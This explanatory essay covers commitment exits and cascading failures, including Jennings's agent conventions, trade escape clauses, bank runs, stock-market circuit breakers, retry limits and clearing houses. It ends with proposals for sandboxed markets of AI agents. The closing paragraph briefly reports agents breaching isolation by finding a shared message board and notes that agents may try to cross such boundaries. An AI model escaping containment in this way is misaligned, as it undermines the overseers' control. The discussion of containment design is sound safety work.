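An agent that leaves a commitment does less damage if the agents relying on it find out in time. In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings uses "convention" for a rule about when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it should do next.

Under one such convention, an agent drops a commitment when it has done what it promised, finds it can't, or no longer has a reason to. If it has succeeded, it tells every agent whose work is related. If it has given up, it tells the agents that can't succeed without it. It also tells those that would merely have benefited, but only if the communication network isn't too busy.

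Agents can reconsider too often. Jennings cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff (1991) in which agents that never reconsidered their plans outperformed those that sometimes did, and the most cautious agents performed worst. A more sophisticated convention becomes more useful when conditions change quickly.

Agents can also report too much. In one system that Jennings describes, agents shared their plans so that others could adjust to them. Reporting every small change could have set off a chain reaction, with each adjustment causing another report, so the agents reported only significant changes. For example, couriers might report only delays of more than ten minutes. A five-minute delay would then go unreported and end with the first courier who had enough spare time to absorb it, but the others would still hear about a breakdown.

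Reporting too little causes different problems. In *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems*, Jennings describes software agents that diagnosed faults in an electricity network and a particle accelerator. When something unexpected happened, some agents waited for results from tasks that others had abandoned, or kept doing work that a teammate knew was obsolete.

Jennings then compared three kinds of team. In the first, agents had only individual goals. In the second, they had joint goals but could abandon them without telling their teammates. In the third, an agent that gave up on a joint goal had to tell its teammates. The third kind of team was significantly more coherent, especially in unpredictable conditions, and needed hardly any extra processing.

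Those agents were on the same side, but self-interested agents might be less open, since a worker hoping that the client will leave first would lose money by announcing its own plans. A contract between such agents may therefore need to require notice before leaving, for example by charging a higher penalty to an agent that leaves without warning.

### Expiry dates, caps and human approval

An expiry date keeps a commitment from taking effect long after the reason for it has gone. If firm C's pledge lapsed after 30 days, someone would have to decide each month whether it still made sense. But expiry can cause trouble when many commitments depend on the same renewal system. In the AWS outage, leases expired because a database was down, and the rush to renew them overloaded the lease manager. Staggering expiry dates spreads out ordinary renewals, but it doesn't help when an outage outlasts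 all the leases.

A cap limits how much an agent can promise in total. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example has $10 in reserve and loses $4 whenever a supplier leaves. It can afford to lose two suppliers at once but not three, so a cap of two such deals would keep it solvent. Using more suppliers is not a substitute for the cap. If the buyer made ten deals, it would lose three suppliers on average, and a shortage that raised every supplier's cost could make it lose all ten, which would cost it $40 and leave it $30 short.

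A cap on each deal is easier to enforce than a cap on the total, because the people an agent deals with may not be able to see one another's contracts. The Airlock designed by Ciliberto and colleagues addresses this by routing all of an agent's actions through one program, which can track the total.

Requiring human approval above a set size has a similar weakness. An agent that needs approval to spend more than $500 can make ten purchases of $400 without asking anyone, so the limit should apply to the running total. The person approving also needs enough time and information to judge each request, and the Patriot crew had only one minute. If a cascade produces 200 requests in a minute, one person can't consider each of them properly, so the system needs a sensible default for those left unanswered.

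Renegotiation can help when both sides want to change a deal. A client and worker who are each waiting for the other to leave could agree to cancel without a penalty. But whoever suggests this first reveals a wish to leave, and the other may then ask for money. Renegotiation also takes time and needs both sides' consent, while an agent can leave on its own by paying a fixed penalty.

### Escape clauses in trade treaties

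Governments have long made agreements with exits. An escape clause lets a country suspend part of a trade treaty without breaking it, for instance by raising a tariff when imports threaten an industry.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains escape clauses in trade agreements with a model of two countries. The countries first agree on a penalty for using the clause, then set their tariffs in each of many periods. Each is tempted to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and neither government can predict how hard its industries will press for protection. Without an escape clause, a government under heavy pressure may break the treaty, and the other's retaliation can end their cooperation. With the clause, it can accept the penalty, protect the industry for a while and then return to the agreement. The other country tolerates this because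 it may need the clause later.

If the penalty for using an escape clause is too low, governments use the clause all the time and the treaty achieves little. If it is too high, they abandon the treaty when the pressure becomes severe. Rosendorff and Milner show that the countries in their model would choose a penalty between these extremes. Rosendorff and Milner think expiry dates and planned renegotiation are more burdensome ways to make a treaty flexible, and so less common.

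Even a carefully chosen penalty for leaving a commitment does little if there is an easier way out, as the history of the main world trade agreement shows. A country that used the agreement's escape clause had to compensate its trading partners or accept equivalent retaliation. It could avoid this by using antidumping rules instead, which allow extra duties on goods that foreign firms sell unfairly cheaply. Bown (2002) reports that from 1987 to 1994, governments took 18 measures under the escape clause and over 700 antidumping measures.

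Rosendorff and Milner argue that these exits need not make commitments less credible, because a government that accepts a penalty for using an escape clause shows that it intends to comply in future, and so keeps its reputation. Countries may also promise more when they have an exit. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that countries with antidumping laws were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The result held after they corrected for the fact that countries planning to join are also more likely to pass such laws.

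A government may be the only one that knows how much political pressure it is under, so it can exaggerate that pressure to justify using a trade treaty's escape clause. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) includes this problem in its model of trade treaties. A waiting period before the government can use the clause again discourages exaggeration, because a government that uses the clause for a minor reason may be unable to use it when it badly needs to.

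The reply about reputation works less well for threats. A supplier that leaves a contract still pays the buyer, but a threat may deter nobody if its maker can cancel it cheaply. In the coin game, Bob would ignore Ann's war program if she could switch it off for a small fee. He would believe the threat only if the penalty for switching it off were larger than her loss from the war, and then she would have no reason to use the exit.

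### When the exit starts the cascade

A right to leave can also cause the kind of cascading failure it is meant to prevent. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows how this can happen to a sound bank.

In a simplified version, 100 people each deposit $100 and the bank invests all of it. Each $100 invested will be worth $120 in a year but would sell for only $80 today. Depositors can withdraw their $100 at any time, and those who wait a year share what is left. To pay out $100 now, the bank has to sell investments that cost it $125.

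| People who withdraw early | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|
| **10** | $117 |
| **40** | $100 |
| **60** | $75 |
| **80** | Nothing |

If only 10 people need their money early, the other 90 do better by waiting. But anyone who expects more than 40 others to withdraw should try to withdraw too, even if they don't need the money and know that the investments are good. A false rumour can therefore ruin the bank, although nobody has committed to withdraw.

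The run happens because depositors who leave don't cover the losses they cause for those who stay. If they received only the $80 that their share of the investments would fetch, everyone else would still get $120, and nobody would have a reason to run. So a bank's exit fee would have to cover the whole loss to the other depositors, even though low penalties worked best in the simulated contract markets. But that fee would fall on depositors who urgently need cash, the people that full withdrawals are meant to help.

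Diamond and Dybvig also considered withdrawal limits and government deposit insurance. A bank that expects ten people to need cash can announce that it will pay only the first ten. Everyone else then knows that waiting will bring them $117, so they don't rush to withdraw. If the bank can't predict how many people will need cash, a limit may leave some of them without it, and deposit insurance can work better.

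Depositors could also give up the option to leave. In Fu and colleagues' simulations, banks failed much less often once depositors could commit to stay. This commitment protects depositors from a panic at a sound bank, but it would also keep them from leaving a bank whose investments have lost their value, so they would share the loss.

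## Halts, buffers and network layout

An exchange or regulator can't rewrite every contract in a market to include a well-chosen exit fee, but it can pause the whole market, slow it down, make its members hold reserves, or change who deals with whom.

### Stopping a stock market

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These circuit breakers slow a cascade and may also lower its gain, although they leave stop-loss orders and margin calls in place. If buyers use the 15 minutes to find cash and work out what shares are worth, each dollar of forced sales will move the price less when trading resumes. The five-second pause in futures trading during the 2010 flash crash seems to have worked this way.

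Regulators have found it hard to choose the triggers. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes several attempts. The first triggers, in 1988, were falls of about 12% and 19% in the Dow Jones index. The exchanges later changed the rules, and a fall of only 4.5% caused the first halt, on 27 October 1997. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the index had dropped far enough to close the market for the day. Many people in the industry thought traders had sold faster because the second trigger was so close to the first and would shut them out. The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10%, but the flash crash, a fall of about 9%, did not reach it. The current first trigger of 7% is a compromise.

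China made a mistake similar to the one in 1997. From the start of 2016, a 5% move in its main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. Both halts happened on 4 January and again on 7 January. DW's *China shares trade suspended* reports that on 7 January the move reached 7% one minute after trading reopened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator's spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump, but accepted that it had done more harm than good.

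### The rush to beat a halt

Suppose an index is down 6.5% and a fund needs cash by tonight. If trading may stop at 7%, the fund has a reason to sell now, and so does everyone else who needs cash. Their sales push the index towards the 7% trigger, which is known as the magnet effect. The halt is meant to lower the gain, or how much further selling each sale causes, but the magnet effect raises it just before the halt.

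*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors in the model don't want to hold shares they may be unable to sell, so they hold them only at a lower price. Prices therefore swing more and more as the market nears the trigger. Trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 showed the same pattern. However, prices usually swing more in a falling market anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern the circuit breaker caused.

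The Chinese evidence covers only four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts increased volatility and made prices slower to adjust. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a few shares that rose to their daily price ceilings during the collapse. On one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger. But not every study of those days has found a magnet effect.

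The US circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9 March** | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| **12 March** | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| **16 March** | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| **18 March** | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group, made up of exchanges and other industry representatives, concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that there was no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It argued, in part, that the index kept falling past 7% each day but never reached 13%. This is weak evidence about 7%, because traders rushing to beat the first halt would have sold before the index fell that far. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the market opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had little time to rush.

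The WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but also brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most. This supports the idea that a halt can lower the gain by giving buyers time. But Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly before the halts, and told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that it would probably have been fine without them.

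The results may differ partly because the triggers differed. The S&P 500 has fallen 7% in a day only 16 times since 1962, while a 5% move was much more common in China. Chen recommends setting the trigger according to how much a market normally moves, and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as a fall in price. In the *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* model, basing the trigger on volatility instead of price weakened the magnet effect.

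South Korea has a narrower halt, called a sidecar, which stops only orders from trading programs. It lasts five minutes and starts when share index futures have moved by at least 5% for one minute. The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026) reports that the sidecar had started 43 times on the main market by 30 July 2026, compared with 26 times during the 2008 crisis. On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after the sidecar until a full circuit breaker stopped the market. Critics say orders pile up during the five minutes and traders rush to place them beforehand. Others say shares were overpriced, and no pause would prevent a fall if investors still want to sell after five minutes. The exchange was still using the same rule on 23 November, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

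A halt may also shift selling to other markets, since investors who can't sell in Seoul may sell in Tokyo. *Japan Stocks Also Panic After Korea's Circuit Breaker* (Seo, 2026) reports that Japanese shares fell faster in June 2026 after a plunge in Korea halted trading there. We can't tell from the timing alone whether the halt contributed, because the same fear was spreading across Asian markets.

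### Halts that lead to more halts

US exchanges also set price bands around the recent average prices of individual shares and funds. If a price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for five minutes. On 24 August 2015, such halts occurred more than 1,000 times in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*.

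*Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the New York Stock Exchange, describes how price bands that were sensible for each security on its own together spread trading halts from one security to another. A market maker that buys a fund usually protects itself by selling related shares or futures. When those stop trading, it can't protect itself, so it becomes less willing to buy the fund. The fund's price is then more likely to fall out of its band, which stops trading in the fund too.

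Market makers told the exchange that they had wanted to buy more that morning. Some feared a market-wide halt would leave them stuck with what they bought, and others had reached the automatic risk limits that US rules require. These firms had an interest in blaming the rules, but other evidence also points to a shortage of buyers. In two of the most heavily traded funds, about 80% fewer shares than usual were available at the best buying and selling prices. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the halts came from both a surge in trading and the firms that normally supply offers withdrawing. Funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were more likely to stop trading, so a common cause explains some of the pattern.

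The reopening rules also caused trouble. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, argued that the halts had worked but that exchanges had different rules for restarting trading. The New York Stock Exchange group responded by extending halts on one of its markets when buy and sell orders were far out of balance. Its main exchange also stopped accepting stop-loss orders, which removed some of the triggers. However, many brokers still accept these orders and send them to an exchange as ordinary sell orders once the price drops far enough.

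### Delays and retry limits

Slowing a cascade gives people more time to stop it, even if its gain stays the same. Suppose one agent starts a chain with a gain of 1.5, and an operator needs five minutes to notice and intervene. If each round takes a minute, about 21 agents will have acted by then. If each round takes ten seconds, more than half a million will have acted, if the network is that large.

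Delays work best when they also stop everyone from acting at once. Suppose 1,000 phones lose their connection to a server that can accept 200 requests a second. If every phone tries again each second until it succeeds, the server gets 1,000 requests, then 800, 600, 400 and 200, or 3,000 in all. If each phone instead waits a random time of up to ten seconds, about 100 requests arrive each second and nearly all succeed on the first try. Engineers call this random variation "jitter" and often combine it with a longer wait after each failure.

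Jitter can't help the stuck server from the earlier example, because it would still receive an average of 240 requests a second and can answer only 100. A rate limit on retries works better. If the apps together may add only one retry for every ten new requests, the server's 80 customers a second produce only 88 requests a second. After a five-second fault, 440 requests would be waiting, and the server would clear them in about 37 seconds. The disadvantage is that some customers see an error when another attempt would have succeeded.

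When several layers of software retry failed requests, engineers can also let only one layer retry. In the shopping app where one button press led to 27 database requests, this would reduce the maximum to three.

A delay is harmful when it holds up the response that would stop the cascade. A power grid that is short of electricity has to cut demand within seconds, and a waiting period would only let more equipment trip.

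### Reserves and spare capacity

Reserves raise a node's threshold. In the earlier example of Gai and Kapadia's banking model, where banks average four borrowers each, raising every bank's capital from $4.5 million to $5.1 million lowers the gain from 1.73 to 0.95. A small increase helps so much here because it lets every bank with exactly four borrowers withstand one default.

The reserve has to be usable. If a regulator insists that a bank keep $5.1 million at all times, the bank can't use that money to absorb a loss without breaking the rule, and may sell investments or cut lending to meet the requirement again. Some capital rules therefore include a requirement that regulators can lower in bad times. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut one such requirement from 1% to zero.

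People may also rush to leave before a reserve falls to a published limit. Under rules that took effect in 2016, some US money market funds could charge fees or block withdrawals once assets they could quickly turn into cash fell below 30% of the total. During the panic of March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds close to that limit. The restrictions were meant to slow a run, but like a circuit breaker with a strong magnet effect, they gave investors another reason to start one. The SEC removed the link between the limit and the restrictions in 2023.

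Shedding load can substitute for spare capacity in a power grid. In the example of four lines that each carry 60 MW and trip above 75 MW, losing one line leaves the others with 80 MW each. If the operator immediately cuts 15 MW of the 240 MW of demand, each remaining line carries 75 MW and stays connected. About 6% of demand goes unmet instead of all of it.

In 2004, Motter showed in simulations that deliberately removing nodes with little load right after the first failure could make a cascade much smaller. These nodes send more through the rest of the network than they carry for others, so removing them frees capacity. But the simulations use the same simplified paths as the earlier model by Motter and Lai, and a real grid can react differently, as in Spain in 2025, when cutting off customers raised a voltage that was already too high.

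### How many links two networks should have

A network can use a neighbouring network's spare capacity to absorb excess load. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht worked out how many links between two networks are best for this.

In the model, units of load arrive at random nodes. When the load on a node equals its number of links, the node tips and sends one unit to each neighbour, which may tip some of them too. A small share of load disappears each time it moves, so the network doesn't fill up. In a single network, a unit arriving at a node with *k* links has about a 1/*k* chance of tipping it, and a tipped node sends out *k* units. Each tipped node therefore tips about one other on average (a gain of about 1), which produces many small cascades and occasionally a huge one.

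Brummitt and colleagues simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, in which each node had three links inside its own network and some also had one to the other network. As the share of nodes with an outside link rose from almost none to 7.5%, the chance of a cascade reaching more than half of one network fell by about 70%. Above 7.5%, the chance rose again.

When a network has only a few links to another, the other network absorbs most of the load it receives, because most cascades are small. With more links, load comes back more easily, and cascades that start in the other network also spread to the first. Extra links also let the networks hold more load, which can feed a larger cascade.

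The best number of links for one network isn't the best for the whole system. The largest cascades across both networks grew as links were added, mainly because of the extra load. Moving existing links instead of adding new ones hardly increased the largest cascades. Spare capacity therefore stops protecting a system once added load uses it up.

The best layout also depends on the size of cascade an operator wants to prevent. Separate networks had the fewest small cascades but more large ones than networks with a few links between them. An operator judged by the number of small cascades might cut the links and make a large one more likely.

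The best number of links between two networks may also differ for each network. When nodes had three links inside one network and four inside the other, the lower-capacity network did best when about 5% of nodes had links to the other network, and the higher-capacity network did best at about 30%. Brummitt and colleagues warn that this difference could lead to a race to build capacity.

Similar effects appeared on maps of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, which had 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. But load in the model doesn't follow the laws of electricity, so 7.5% isn't a target for a real grid.

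### Islands and hubs

Some networks can split into separate parts when trouble starts, which power engineers call islanding. When the lines between Spain and France tripped in April 2025, the separation helped protect the rest of Europe but cut off outside support for Spain and Portugal. An island needs enough generation to meet its own demand. If it has 300 MW of generation and 400 MW of demand, it must cut off 100 MW of demand at once or fail. Banks in separate groups face the same problem, since each group has less money to absorb a loss.

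Protecting a few well-chosen nodes can work without removing any links. In the earlier example of Watts's model, where nodes average four links and have a threshold of 0.18, the gain is 1.73. Nodes with exactly five links make up about 16% of the network. Making them immune to a single active neighbour lowers the gain to 0.95, while protecting the same number of nodes at random lowers it only to about 1.46.

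The best nodes to protect are those with many links that a single active neighbour can still tip. Protecting the nodes with the most links would achieve nothing at this stage, because a node with six or more links already withstands one active neighbour. In a team of AI agents, the best node to protect may well be the hub, and one mode of Xie and colleagues' claim-checking layer concentrates on such influential agents.

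### A clearing house in the middle

Financial markets often replace debts between members with a single hub, called a clearing house. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so each member owes money only to the clearing house or is owed money only by it.

In the earlier chain of $100 debts from A to B, B to C and C to D, a fire left A with only $40. With a clearing house, what B owes cancels what B is owed, and the same is true for C. The remaining debts are $100 from A to the clearing house and $100 from the clearing house to D.

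If default destroys half of what a firm has, A pays $20 and the clearing house is $80 short. B and C keep their money, and the total loss is $80 instead of the $115 in the original chain. The clearing house has removed two links through which the default could spread.

Somebody still has to cover the $80. Clearing houses collect margin from each member and keep a shared fund for losses that the margin doesn't cover. If these reserves total $100, D receives everything it is owed. If they total $50, D is $30 short and the clearing house has failed, so its promises to every other member fail too.

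Clearing houses have come close to failing. In September 2018, one Norwegian power trader's losses used up about €107 million of the shared fund at Nasdaq's clearing house in Sweden, so other members paid for trades they had no part in. In October 1987, Hong Kong's futures market needed a rescue because the company that guaranteed its trades didn't have enough money. A clearing house can also spread stress without failing, because it asks all its members for more margin when prices move sharply, as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did in October 1987.

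### Testing the whole network

In the line of five firms, each firm would pass a test on its own. An inspector could check that C stops when B stops and continues otherwise, and find nothing wrong. The danger comes from the links between firms, which the test leaves out. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, makes the same point about AI agents, that a group of individually safe agents isn't necessarily safe as a whole.

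They recommend starting with simulations, then exposing the agents to the real world in stages, while deliberately attacking the system and recording how it behaves. Any single test may fail to measure what matters, so they look for agreement between different kinds of evidence. Their advice is for an organisation that controls all the agents, so it doesn't cover open markets, where a developer can't choose which agents to test.

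Simulation can show that a chain of failures is possible and which links it would follow, but it can show how likely the chain is only if the simulated agents behave like the real ones. Rare cascades are also easy to miss. If one shock in 1,000 causes a collapse, a system has about a 74% chance of surviving 300 test shocks.

A small pilot can also be misleading because each agent may have more links in a larger network. Suppose each pair of agents has a 2% chance of being linked, and one active neighbour is enough to trigger any agent. With 20 agents, each has about 0.4 links on average and the gain is about 0.4, so cascades die out. With 200 agents of the same kind, following the same rules, the average is about four links and the gain is about 4, so a cascade can spread widely. Staged deployment therefore has to include measuring how many links form as the network grows, and keeping a way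 to return to the previous stage.

In a standard stress test, bank regulators give every bank the same hypothetical recession and check whether each would have enough capital. This catches failures with a common cause, but it can miss those that arise when banks respond to each other.

The Bank of England tried a broader test in 2023 and 2024. It asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would act in a sudden market shock, then looked at the combined effect and asked them again. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that said they would not want to lend in those conditions. Neither side's plan alone would have revealed this mismatch. But the answers were predictions, and a firm may behave differently when its own money is at risk.

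### Who can see it and who can stop it

European Union rules require firms that trade by computer to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange. In the United States, brokers must have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits.

Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show why people need to know which switch to use. Faulty software at the American firm sent a flood of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly. A kill switch would have stopped further orders, although it wouldn't have undone the trades already made.

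A firm's kill switch mainly protects the firm itself. A market maker that cancels all its orders also withdraws its offers to buy, so a crash can deepen if many firms do this at once. A firm can't judge that risk alone because it sees its own orders but not other firms' plans.

Exchanges see more, but they still have to coordinate. In March 2020, staff from the stock and futures exchanges joined a conference call before each market-wide halt. Stock trading stopped automatically, but the futures exchange had to stop related trading manually. It did so about a minute later, after another 4,400 contracts had traded, and that delay could be too long in a faster market.

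The person or program that controls the switch also needs to know when not to use it, because a halt can keep people from meeting other commitments. One safeguard is to let a single operator start a short pause but require several parties to agree before extending it.

### Limits for markets of AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose building markets for AI agents and limiting the connections between those markets and the rest of the economy. They call such a market a sandbox and use "permeability" to mean how easily trouble can cross its boundary. They argue that the limits have to be in place before trouble starts, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react.

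One proposal is to give the agents their own currency, which they could use to buy computing time from one another. People would oversee its exchange for ordinary money and could restrict that exchange if prices in the agents' market collapsed, to keep the losses from spreading to the wider economy. This would weaken the links between the two economies but not reduce how strongly the agents amplify one another's shocks, so their market could still collapse. A limit on exchanging the currency could also start a run if agents expected it to tighten.

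A completely sealed market would be useless, since agents have to buy things for people and deal with businesses. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single party controls how permeable the boundary is. Each firm gains by connecting its agents to one more useful service, while everyone shares the added risk. Tomašev and colleagues expect an open market to emerge by default unless governments and companies coordinate.

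A circuit breaker would need something to measure, and a market of agents may have no equivalent of the S&P 500. An operator could instead count how many commitments take effect each minute, or estimate how many new commitments each one triggers. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that no one may be able to see the whole system, because different people and organisations control the agents. If agents could see the count, they might rush to act before it reached the limit that triggers a halt.

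*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes designs but reports no results from a working market, and nobody appears to have tried a market-wide halt or a separate currency in a large, open market of AI agents. Existing trading rules cover AI agents that trade on a regulated exchange, but not agents that hire each other elsewhere. Isolation failed in an unplanned test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents found a shared message board. People would need to test a boundary around a market of agents regularly by trying to get through it, because the agents may try too.
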